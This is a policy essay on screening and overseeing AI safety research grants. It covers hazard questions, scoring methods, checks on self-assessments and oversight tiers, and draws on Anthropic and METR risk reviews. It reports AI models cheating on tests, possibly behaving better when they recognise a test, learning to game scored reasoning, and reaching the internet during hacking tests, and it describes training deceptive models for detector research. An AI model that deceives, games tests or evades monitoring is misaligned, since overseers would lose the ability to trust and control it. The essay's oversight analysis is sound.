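These are good questions, but the Fund put them to everyone and judged the answers alongside impact, feasibility and equity. The published criteria don't say whether a strong score elsewhere could make up for a weak safety plan. A separate screen avoids that problem, because its only job is to decide which proposals need a closer look. For AI safety work, five questions would cover most of the known dangers:

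- Will the project use a model that its developer has not released?
- Will any model run with reduced safeguards, or will the researchers remove them?
- Could a model reach the internet, or any system outside the project, if one setting were wrong?
- Will the researchers train a model to deceive, sabotage or otherwise misbehave?
- Will the project release model weights (the parameters that make a trained model work), or findings that could help someone do harm?

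As in biology, one yes is enough to flag a proposal. "We don't know" should count as a yes.

The question about unreleased models serves the same purpose as NTI's category for agents of unknown risk. Before release, people may know little about what a model can do, and testing is partly meant to find out. Learning that a model is better at hacking than anyone expected is useful, but it becomes a serious problem if the machines aren't secure.

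Asking what a single mistake could expose is more useful than asking whether the models will have internet access. Irregular's clients would have answered no to the internet question in good faith, and the screen would have missed the tests that went wrong. Asking about mistakes would also flag the UK AI Security Institute's test, where the internet access was deliberate.

The screen should count training a model to misbehave as a risk even when it is only a step towards something else, such as a lie detector for AI models, so whoever runs the screen should read the methods as well as the summary. The screen should ask separately about what the project will release, because a release can create a hazard after the research is over. For example, a grantee can't recall model weights that other people have already downloaded.

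Any list of questions will miss some risks. For example, a study of how well a model can manipulate volunteers could pass all five questions, since it might use a public model with its filters on and publish only averages. The screener should therefore be free to flag a proposal for a reason that isn't on the list, and should record the reason so the funder can improve the questions.

A short screen takes little time. At 20 minutes each, screening the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals would take about 34 hours. If the screen flagged 25 for detailed assessments of two days each, those would take another 50 working days, compared with 202 for assessing all 101. These times are guesses, but the saving comes mainly from the share of proposals that the screen clears without a detailed assessment, which should be most of them in a programme with a lot of theory.

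The funder also needs enough information to answer the questions. NTI suggests including them in the call for proposals, which is better than asking applicants for the information later. A one-page summary like the one Thinking Machines asks for could easily leave out whether the test machines have an outside connection. Even with a full application, the funder will have to check some of the answers.

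### From a flag to a decision

Three hypothetical projects show how the rest of the procedure might work. Project A would give a new institute £900,000 for theoretical research. Project B would give a university team £150,000 to train small models to deceive, so that others can test methods of detecting deception on them. Project C would pay an experienced security firm £80,000 to test how well an unreleased model can hack with its safeguards reduced.

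The answer to every screening question is no for Project A, so its screening ends there. Its finances still need attention, because a new institute has no audits or track record to examine.

Project B gets a yes for training models to misbehave, and probably another for release. The assessor would want to know how capable the models are, since a small model that lies badly can't do much damage if it leaks. The method may be the greater hazard, if someone could apply it to a much larger model. The team might also make the experiment safer by teaching its models to lie about something harmless, such as the rules of a card game, if that would test the detectors equally well.

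Project C needs the most work. The size of the possible harm depends on what the model could reach if the isolation failed, and how good it might be at attacking what it found. The probability depends on things like the number of runs, who last confirmed that the machines were offline, and whether anyone would notice if they weren't. A safer design may exist here too. If the model needs software tools, the firm could copy them onto the closed network beforehand instead of letting the model download them.

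NTI's four requirements mostly transfer to this kind of work, but the requirement of substantial near-term benefit is an awkward fit. Taken literally, it could rule out Project B, whose results might not improve any real model for years. NTI wrote it for research that might start a pandemic, where a strict test makes sense. For most AI safety projects, it seems more reasonable to ask for a plausible benefit and reserve the strict version for the highest hazards. The requirement to look for a safer route to the same knowledge should apply to every flagged project, since looking takes little effort and sometimes removes the hazard altogether.

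The funder can then approve B on condition that only named staff can reach the weights and that the team agrees a release plan before training begins. For C, it might require that somebody outside the test team confirm before the first run that the machines have no route to the internet, and that a named person have authority to stop the test. The funder should also pay for the security check, because £10,000 is an eighth of C's budget and a firm that has to cover the cost itself will be tempted to do the check badly. If the firm or the model's developer won't let anyone verify the isolation, the funder should refuse the grant, however good the firm's reputation is.

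### Three ways to combine the scores

NTI's questions lead to a judgement rather than a numerical score, which works well for one proposal at a time. A funder with dozens of projects also has to decide which deserve the most staff time, and will probably want numbers for that. The usual approach is to rate each project on several factors, using a short scale, and combine the ratings into a total. The way the funder combines them can greatly change which projects rank highest.

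Suppose the funder rates a project's hazard from 1 to 5. A 1 means the worst likely outcome is a wrong paper. A 3 means the project creates something that could do limited harm if it leaked. A 5 means one failure could let a capable model attack outsiders' systems or give serious help to someone planning mass harm. The funder also rates how weak the organisation's capacity is, from 1 to 5. An organisation with experienced staff, sound systems and a good record gets a 1, and one with nobody in charge of security or accounts gets a 5. The funder then adds as many as three points for the size of the grant.

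| | A: theory | B: deceptive models | C: cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | £900,000 | £150,000 | £80,000 |
| Hazard | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Weakness in capacity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Points for grant size | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three added | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Hazard times weakness | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Order by hazard alone | Third | Second | First |

Adding the points puts Project A, the theorists, first. The project has almost no way of hurting anyone outside it, but it is large and new, and in a sum those facts can outweigh a low hazard. The total therefore measures money and management risks, though it is presented as a measure of safety. Dropping the points for grant size gives A, B and C scores of 5, 5 and 6, which puts C first by only one point. A slightly harsher score for A's management would have tied A with C.

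Multiplying weakness by hazard has a better rationale, because expected harm is the probability of an accident times the damage it would do. If weakness stands for probability and hazard for damage, the product should rank the projects correctly. It puts B first and C second.

The scores only show order, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. On this scale, a model loose on other people's computers is only five times as bad as a wrong paper, which is implausible. If each step up the scale meant just twice the harm of the one below, the three hazards would be 1, 4 and 16, and the products would be 4, 8 and 16. Project C would then come first by a wide margin, although the projects themselves would be unchanged.

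Multiplying the marks also lowers a project's score sharply when the firm has a good reputation. Project C scores 5 because the assessor gave the firm the best possible mark for capacity. The next mark down would double its score to 10, well above the others. The result therefore depends on the assessor's confidence in the firm, and the 2026 incidents are a reason for caution about relying on that confidence.

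A simpler rule is to let hazard alone set a project's minimum tier, or level of oversight. Weak capacity can raise the project above that minimum, but strong capacity can't take it below. Project C's minimum is then at least as high as B's, and B's at least as high as A's, wherever the funder draws the lines between tiers. Project A's weakness in managing money can still justify close financial checks.

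This only works if the assessor rates the hazard as if the safeguards had failed. Otherwise the firm running C could argue that the hazard is only a 2 because the model is contained in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and all of Irregular's clients could have argued the same.

The rule has two drawbacks. A careful firm gets the same minimum oversight as a careless one, which seems unfair and gives it less reason to improve. It should at least find the conditions easier to meet, since it will already have the logs and procedures the funder asks for. The rule also depends heavily on the hazard rating, so an assessor who underrates a hazard will get the tier wrong however well the rest of the form is done. That is a good reason to have two people rate the hazard of any flagged project separately and discuss any difference.

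### Whether scores predict trouble

All these formulas assume that a higher score means more trouble. Clinical trials offer an unusually direct test of that assumption. A large trial runs at many hospitals, called sites, and the organisers can't visit them all, so some visit the ones that set off the most triggers, which are warnings that might include late paperwork, a high rate of missing data or a departure from the trial's rules. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) is the full report of the TEMPER study, which tested whether these scores picked out the sites with serious problems.

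The researchers worked with three cancer trials, each with more than 100 sites and between 10 and 17 triggers. At regular meetings, the trial teams chose sites to visit, usually those with the highest scores. For each chosen site, software looked for a low-scoring site in the same trial that had a similar number of patients and had been in the study for a similar time. Monitors visited both sites and made the same planned checks, in most cases within four weeks of each other. A committee that didn't know which sites the teams had chosen reviewed the serious findings.

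Between 2013 and 2016 the monitors visited 42 such pairs. The average score was 4.0 at the triggered sites and 0.8 at the others. The researchers counted the sites with at least one Major or Critical problem that nobody had found from the central data. Critical problems were those that could seriously affect patients or cast doubt on key data.

| Sites with at least one new problem | High-scoring | Low-scoring | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
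|---|---|---|---|
| Major or Critical | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| The same, without re-consent problems | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) |
| The same, without any consent problems | 69% | 45% | 24 (3 to 44) |
| Critical only | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The scores barely predicted which sites had serious problems, the study's main measure. The researchers had expected such problems at about 70% of high-scoring sites and had designed the study to detect a difference if the rate at the other sites was 40%. They found problems at nearly every site, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

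The scores look better in the other rows. Many of the problems concerned re-consent, where a site has to ask patients to sign a new form after the safety information changes. Before anyone had looked at the results, the review committee recommended an analysis that excluded these problems, because the changes were typically minor and the sites could have told patients about them in other ways. That timing makes the 26-point difference more credible than one found by trying several analyses. The scores seem to have contained some information, but Stenning and colleagues still judged them not discriminating enough and called for better triggers.

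For a funder, the most worrying result is that 34 of the 71 sites with a serious finding were in the low-scoring group. Visiting only the high-scoring sites would have missed almost half of the sites with serious findings, including 8 of the 23 with a Critical finding. A low score may justify fewer checks, but not skipping them entirely.

TEMPER also bears on the points for grant size. The researchers made ten extra visits to sites that had recruited many patients, to see whether size predicted trouble. Once they set aside consent problems, which increase with the number of forms, the largest sites did no worse than the rest. A hospital's patient count is only loosely comparable to the value of a grant, but this is the study's closest test of size, and it doesn't support adding those points. Only three triggers had even a modest link with serious findings: slow answers to questions about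 data, departures from the trial's rules, and a general sense of concern among the trial staff. An AI safety funder could watch for all three once a project is running, but could use only the last when reading a proposal.

The results apply only partly to scoring a project before funding it. The trial teams scored sites that had been running for nearly six years on average, whereas a funder has to score a plan. The sites' problems were also common and mostly small, and none threatened a trial's results or raised a trial-wide safety issue. An AI model breaking into a company is much rarer and much worse, so scores that are poor at predicting common problems may be no better at predicting an event like that.

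TEMPER also tested something closer to capacity than to hazard. The sites in each pair were running the same trial, so the scores mostly reflected how well each hospital was doing its job. If such scores are unreliable even with years of data behind them, a funder should be reluctant to let a good capacity score cancel out a high hazard score, as multiplication did for Project C. The study gives no evidence on whether people can rate hazard accurately.

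A follow-up study suggests that asking specific questions may help more than refining the scoring formula. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) checked whether the organisers could have prevented or caught each of the 312 Major and Critical findings from the TEMPER visits without going to the site. They concluded that this was theoretically possible for 306 (98%). Having sites keep a log of which patients had signed the new form would have dealt with 163. An AI safety funder might similarly ask for the dated result of the applicant's last test of whether a machine could reach the internet, instead of asking the applicant to rate its own security out of five.

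Cragg and colleagues acknowledge that the 98% is a best case. It assumes that somebody pays for dozens of new central checks. They asked trial staff which checks were feasible, but only 87 of the 450 people they approached replied.

A funder can test its own scores by comparing its recorded scores with what its checks later find, provided it also checks some low-scoring projects. It will learn slowly from a small number of grants. TEMPER needed 84 visits to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, and a programme with 60 grants would have a smaller sample even if it visited every one. Funders that used the same questions and scale could pool their results and learn sooner.

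## Why a grantee's own risk rating needs checking

Most of the facts behind a funder's risk scores come from the applicant, and many funders also ask applicants to rate the risk themselves. This is a sensible starting point because the people who designed an experiment know it best and can fill in a form in an hour, while an outsider might need days to learn the same things.

A self-assessment can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The grantee may have a reason to rate the hazard low, or may not have foreseen what could go wrong. The question may be so vague that honest people answer it differently. The grantee may trust a safeguard that isn't working. A rating that was right at the time of application may be wrong a year later.

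### When researchers have to flag their own work

US policy on dual-use biological research (work with a legitimate aim that could also help someone do harm) has long relied on investigators to recognise when their own projects are hazardous. The government's 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that on 5 May the White House issued an executive order telling its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026.

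The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means giving a biological agent properties that could seriously harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) says that the old rules relied mainly on lists, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent. Institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research, including projects already under way. If a project might fall under the ban, an independent body reviews it before it can be funded.

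That body is an improvement on letting each funding agency review its own projects, but researchers and universities have to identify the hazardous work first, as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as making the lead investigator responsible. If the investigator, the university and the agency all miss a problem, the independent reviewers will probably never see the project.

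The investigator also has a strong reason to avoid putting a project in the banned category, because the project would then lose its federal funding. An investigator who wrongly leaves it out risks up to five years without federal life sciences funding, but only if somebody finds out. Most scientists are surely more honest than this calculation suggests, but incentives like these can change what people report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors working for the factories they inspected reported much lower emissions than independent checks found.

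Scientists complain mainly that the new policy's wording is vague. The article on 虎嗅网 quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, as warning that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Other researchers said they couldn't tell in advance whether an experiment would break it. In an earlier round of enforcement in 2025, the government paused 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The new policy leaves the details to guidance from each agency, and the 120 days allowed for writing it ended in November.

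When a question about risk is worded vaguely, a cautious researcher flags harmless work, while a confident one decides that a more dangerous project doesn't count. If an AI safety form asked whether a project "could pose significant risks", the answers would probably depend as much on the applicant's temperament as on how dangerous the project is.

### What Anthropic left out of its February assessment

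Anthropic, though not a grantee, publishes unusually detailed assessments of its own risks, and one of them turned out to be wrong. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The rating depended partly on classifiers, automated filters that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic listed the people who could use its stronger models without these classifiers: up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

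The list left out about 50,000 workers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, who talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges, between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic now thinks that, before April, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

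In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it changed its February rating for these weapons from very low to low. In the August report it separately raised the rating for harm caused by misaligned models from very low to low, which it attributed to the incidents in hacking tests.

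The mistake probably did no harm. Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything people had written on the platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people were trying to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

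Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic was hiding the problem in February. Its staff had carefully written up the exemptions they knew about, but they didn't know about this gap, so an appeal to be more honest or a heavier penalty for lying would have made no difference. Anthropic wrote that, after the discovery, it thought other unknown problems of this kind were more likely than it had believed.

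### Safeguards that people thought were working

A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers on the feedback platforms and the logging of flagged conversations, which was the usual way of noticing a problem. Anthropic could still have truthfully stated on a form that it used classifiers to block biological misuse.

The August report contains other examples. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it had repeatedly believed it had fixed nearly all the faults that let a model's written reasoning affect its score in training, and then found more. Scoring the reasoning can teach a model to write whatever scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The fault affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive AI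 behaviour out of the training data were also misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Irregular made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it relied on a routine name check that had missed a real website.

People tend to rate a safeguard as they designed it, because that is the version they remember. The funder needs to know how the safeguard is running now, which only a recent test can show.

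### Ratings that nobody revises

When Anthropic published its February rating, the gap on its feedback platforms was already about nine months old. The gap lasted until April, and the public correction came in August. During this time Anthropic was putting new models behind the same safeguards, so the hazard could grow. In a separate incident in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers.

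Anthropic plans to publish a new assessment every three to six months, so it can regularly correct the last one. A grantee that rates its project only in the application has no set time to revise that rating. The funder should ask for a new rating on fixed dates and whenever the model, the tools or the test environment changes. These updates help only if grantees send them on time. EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, filed one required progress report nearly two years late.

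### How METR tested Anthropic's ratings

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's self-assessments since a pilot in October 2025, published as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Two reviews from 2026 show what an outsider can find by checking a rating.

The earlier of the two covered sabotage, meaning actions by an AI model itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had rated this risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full text, including five passages that it removed from the public version. It also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's review took about three weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating and also judged each of the four main claims behind it.

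| Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | Weakness METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Yes | Opus 4.6 cheated on some tests, which is weak evidence of bad goals |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Yes | Anthropic never specified how much bad behaviour would count as evidence |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise that a test is artificial and behave better |
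| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Yes | Anthropic hadn't measured hidden reasoning directly, with a full effort to bring it out |

METR's doubt about the third claim affects the second, because a test that finds nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have fooled it. METR added that it would have been less confident in the overall rating if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR therefore agreed partly because of evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic first wrote the assessment.

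The other review concerned the risk of AI automating scientific research and speeding it up dangerously. Anthropic had rated this risk very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff who put the chance at 40% and staff who put it at zero would have given the same answer, so 16 such answers can't establish that the risk is very low.

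METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The introduction said that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the crucial table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and four settled on the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

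METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. But following up only on high answers biases the result even without pressure. People who had misread the question and answered too low did not get the same chance to correct their answers.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It ultimately agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field. The rating was probably right, but the survey could not establish that.

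The checking improved Anthropic's work. After Anthropic revised the sabotage assessment, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. But Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews, which limited METR's independence. METR hopes to remove this power in future. Anthropic did not use the veto, although METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to protect confidential information.

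METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February report, where Anthropic had left out its feedback platforms. It might have missed the omission anyway, because a reviewer who relies on a company's description of its own systems is more likely to notice a weak argument than a missing fact. This is one reason to want outside reviewers who start by examining the systems themselves. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which covers a later rating of this kind, urges Anthropic to have third parties conduct independent risk assessments.

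The public also can't count on a review happening. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's policy requires a review only if a model passes a very high bar for capability and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report. A funder shouldn't leave it to a grantee to decide whether its risk rating gets checked.

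### Asking for facts and evidence

The simplest improvement is to ask grantees for facts instead of ratings. A grantee asked "How likely is misuse of the model?" may answer optimistically. There is less room for optimism if the question is "Who can use the model with its filters off, and on what date did you last count them?", and it is easier to prove that an answer is false.

Answers to factual questions can also be incomplete. Anthropic's list of people without classifiers, for example, was missing 50,000 names. The staff who wrote it seem to have started from the exemptions the company had granted. They would probably have found the gap if they had compared the total number of conversations with the number the classifiers had processed. So the form should also ask where each answer came from, and the funder should trust a count taken from the system more than one taken from memory.

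When a question needs a judgement, the funder should follow METR's advice on Anthropic's survey by wording it neutrally and either including an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage. If the funder follows up on surprising answers, it should also follow up on a few unsurprising ones.

The grantee can support its important answers with evidence, such as the output of a network test or a list of accounts exported from the system. This catches people who were sure a safeguard was on but hadn't checked. But the grantee chooses what to attach, and a test from Monday doesn't prove the machine was still offline on Friday. Somebody also has to read all the evidence, so it makes sense to ask for it only where a different answer would change how closely the funder oversees the project. Under that rule, a theorist should be able to finish the form without attaching anything.

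### Using a second rater

A second rater should work from the project plan and the evidence without seeing the grantee's score, because people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. In its reviews, METR started from Anthropic's conclusion and assessed how well the argument supported it, which is a good way to test an argument but a poor way to get an independent estimate.

Even a blind rater will miss a hazard that the grantee left out of the plan. Raters from the grantee's field may also share its assumptions, as most people in AI testing apparently shared one about internet access before July 2026. A security engineer who knows little about AI may be more useful than another alignment researcher. Small funders that can't afford outside raters could swap forms.

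Anthropic tried a cheaper kind of second reader for its August report. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Few human reviewers get that much access, but the model came from the company under review and had read the draft before assessing it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fully addressing them because it ran out of time. A funder should get its second rating early enough to act on it.

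### What checking a tenth of the forms would show

A funder that can't re-rate every harmless-looking project can back-check a random sample, which means having someone else repeat the assessment to see whether the first was accurate. Suppose grantees have rated 200 projects as low hazard. The funder picks 20 at random, and a second rater finds that 3 of them, or 15%, should have been rated higher. The best estimate is then that 30 of the 200 ratings are too low.

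The estimate is very uncertain because the 20 forms the funder drew might be unusually good or bad. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 wrong forms out of 200, which would make the forms fairly reliable, to 73, or from 4% to about 37%. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side, the funder would have to check roughly 100 of the 200 forms.

A sample with no errors is only weak evidence that the rest of the forms are accurate. If 20 of the 200 forms rated the risk too low, a check of 20 would still find none of them about 11% of the time. The problem is worse for smaller programmes, because a tenth of 60 grants is only 6. If 12 of the 60 forms rated the risk too low, a check of 6 would miss them all about a quarter of the time. A small funder could combine its results over several years.

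The second rater also makes mistakes. A rater who wrongly raises the score of 1 in 20 sound projects would produce, on average, nearly one false alarm among the 17 sound forms in this sample, so one of the 3 apparent errors might not be real. The funder should discuss each disagreement with the grantee before counting it as an error.

Back-checks measure how far the funder can trust its forms overall. They are a poor way to catch a single very dangerous project, because checking a random tenth of the forms will miss it nine times out of ten. Any project that the screening questions flag therefore needs a full assessment, whatever the sample shows about the rest. The checks should still make grantees more careful if they can't predict whose forms the funder will check.

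### Penalising concealment but not high ratings

Grantees will rate their own risk honestly only if doing so doesn't hurt them too much. This is hard to arrange, as US biology policy shows. It has stiff penalties for breaking the rules, but an investigator who admits that a project belongs in the banned category also loses its funding. For research that could start a pandemic, a ban may be justified even though it discourages honesty. Most AI safety projects are less dangerous, and a funder can usually respond to a high rating by paying for better security or helping to redesign the experiment. It will sometimes have to refuse funding, so grantees will still take some risk by being honest.

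Public embarrassment can work like a penalty. Anthropic disclosed the problem with its feedback platforms partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps, and got alarming headlines for it. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have no such gaps, but it is at least as likely that they haven't looked or prefer not to say. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, was grateful for the disclosure and thought slightly better of the company afterward. Funders should react similarly when a grantee reports a fault that nobody else had found.

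A grantee conceals a risk if it leaves out a relevant fact it knew or gives an answer it knew to be false. Concealment is hard to prove from a rating, because the grantee can claim it thought the risk was low. It is easier to prove from answers to factual questions, because the funder can compare a dated answer with the grantee's records from the same week.

A rule that punishes grantees only for what they knew rewards them for not looking. The funder can address this by requiring a few specific checks, such as testing whether the machines can reach the internet. Skipping the test would then break the agreement whatever the grantee knew, but running it and reporting a bad result would not.

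## Setting oversight tiers and the thresholds between them

A hazard rating is useful only if it determines what the grantee and funder must do. Few funders can design separate oversight for every project, so they need tiers, each with fixed duties for the grantee and fixed checks for the funder to carry out. If the call for proposals describes these tiers, applicants can see what a dangerous experiment would commit them to, and some may choose a safer one.

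Three tiers are probably enough. In the TEMPER study of clinical trials, scores barely separated hospitals with serious problems from the rest, so a funder using seven tiers would be claiming more precision than anyone has shown. Each extra boundary also gives applicants another threshold to dispute.

### Three tiers

A project's hazard rating, on the five-point scale used to score projects A, B and C, sets its minimum oversight tier. Each tier includes all the duties of the tier below and adds its own.

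| Tier | What puts a project there | What the grantee must do | What the funder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, standard | Hazard 1: the worst likely outcome is a wrong paper | Report once a year; tell the funder before any answer to the screening questions changes | Read the report; back-check a random sample of ratings |
| 2, enhanced | Hazard 2 or 3: the project makes or uses something that could do limited harm if it leaked | Name someone responsible for safety; list who can reach the models; agree a release plan before training starts | Get a second hazard rating; approve the release plan; compare the access list with records from the system |
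| 3, high | Hazard 4 or 5: one failure could seriously harm people outside the project | Show before the first run that the safeguards work; give a named person authority to stop; stop and report when a listed event happens | Have someone outside the team check the set-up; approve the start; keep someone available to answer a report the same day |

Project A, the £900,000 theory project, goes in Tier 1. The new institute's accounts need monitoring, but that doesn't justify requiring theorists to list who can log in to a server. Financial checks should therefore be separate from the safety tiers and have their own threshold.

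Project B, which trains small models to deceive, goes in Tier 2. It would move to Tier 3 if the university had nobody securing its machines.

Project C, the £80,000 test of how well an unreleased model can hack, goes in Tier 3, however good the security firm's record is.

### What a money threshold is good for

Public funders usually base their oversight thresholds on amounts of money. In the United States, an organisation that spends enough federal grant money in a year has to submit a "single audit" of how it used the money. The Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit* gives the threshold as $750,000, or $1 million for financial years that start on or after 1 October 2024. Organisations that spend less are exempt. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) raised the threshold in its *Guidance for Federal Financial Assistance* (2024).

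Exempting small recipients makes sense because the audits are costly for the government and time-consuming for grant recipients, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department. HHS OIG says the audits are meant to protect federal funds. A monetary threshold suits that purpose well because a grantee can't misspend more than it receives. Both sides can also find the figure in the accounts without an expert.

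The same threshold is nearly useless for sorting projects by hazard. A £1 million threshold would catch none of A, B and C. A £500,000 threshold would catch only A, the least hazardous of the three. To catch C, the funder would have to lower the threshold to £80,000, which would also catch A, B and probably nearly every grant in the Alignment Project.

The American rule counts an organisation's total federal spending, so a large university running a project like B would probably need an audit because of its other grants. The auditors would check the team's spending but not who could copy the deceptive models.

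### Hazard thresholds and event thresholds

A hazard threshold depends on what the project does. In NTI's screen for biology, for example, research on a pathogen that could cause an epidemic goes to detailed assessment whatever the size of the grant. But someone has to judge whether a project meets the threshold, usually from what the applicant reports.

An event threshold applies once the work is under way, for example when a result passes an agreed level or a new model becomes available. It lets a funder respond to things nobody knew at the start, but only if somebody notices the event and reports it.

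A funder needs thresholds based on money, hazard and events. It can use the amount of money to decide how closely to check the accounts, the level of hazard to set the starting tier, and events to decide when to change the tier.

### How people stay just below a line

Until 2014, New York had the country's strictest audit rules for charities. A charity that asked for donations needed an independent accountant to review its financial statements once its yearly revenue passed $100,000, and to audit them once it passed $250,000. A review costs less than an audit because the accountant doesn't do enough testing to judge the risk of fraud.

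If the rules did not affect the revenue charities reported, the number of charities at each level should change smoothly across the two lines. St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, checked this with data on 30,841 New York charities and nearly 400,000 in other states, and found that the New York charities bunched just below both lines. Those near the $100,000 line reported about $1,300 less revenue than expected, and those near the $250,000 line about $1,400 less.

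These amounts are only about 1.3% and 0.6% of the thresholds. The study can't show how many charities turned money away and how many failed to report it. But even a modest accounting bill led some charities to change the figures they gave the state.

Officials who spend public money also manipulate thresholds. In 2006 the Czech Republic let public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values, and officials estimated those values themselves. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts clustered just below the new thresholds, especially in construction and services. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. Palguta and Pertold thought some officials were probably doing worse than avoiding paperwork, since hidden ownership helps an official favour a friend.

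*Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Italian public works, with substantial manipulation just below the values at which officials lose some of their discretion. This occurred in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected officials.

An AI safety funder should therefore watch its own staff as well as its applicants. A grants officer who likes a project and wants it to start in March has a reason to write £495,000 instead of £505,000, or to rate a hazard 3 when it should be a 4.

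All this evidence comes from thresholds set in money, where it is easy to land just under the line. That isn't possible with a yes-or-no question, but people can argue about its wording. For example, a team might train a model for some unrelated purpose and find that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Asked whether they have removed any safeguards, they might say no, because they didn't mean to. The funder would do better to ask whether the model still refuses dangerous requests in the form the team will run.

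### Making thresholds harder to dodge

The simplest defence against splitting grants to stay under a threshold is to apply the threshold to their total. The single audit threshold already does this. Ashworth (2024), in *Audit Threshold Increases to $1M In Final Revisions to Subpart F*, explains that it applies to all the federal awards an organisation spends in its financial year, so an organisation cannot avoid the audit by taking four grants of $300,000 instead of one of $1.2 million.

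Related grants can be more hazardous together than separately. The team behind Project B could apply for one grant to develop its training method on small models and another to help a partner use the method on a large one. Each might look like a Tier 2 project, but together they would produce a capable model that lies well. The funder should rate related grants as one project and ask applicants what other funding they have for connected work.

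Phasing duties in also helps, because it makes staying below the line less profitable. Suppose every grant above £500,000 needs an audit that costs the grantee £20,000. An applicant who needs £505,000 is better off asking for £499,000, giving up £6,000 to avoid a £20,000 bill. If the duty that starts at £500,000 costs only £3,000, and the full audit starts at a higher threshold, asking for £499,000 leaves the applicant £3,000 worse off. New York's rules had two steps, and charities still bunched at both, so phasing probably reduces the problem without ending it.

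Safety duties should be phased so that they don't increase too steeply between tiers. A team will fight hard over a one-point rise in its hazard rating if that rise takes it from one form a year to weekly inspections.

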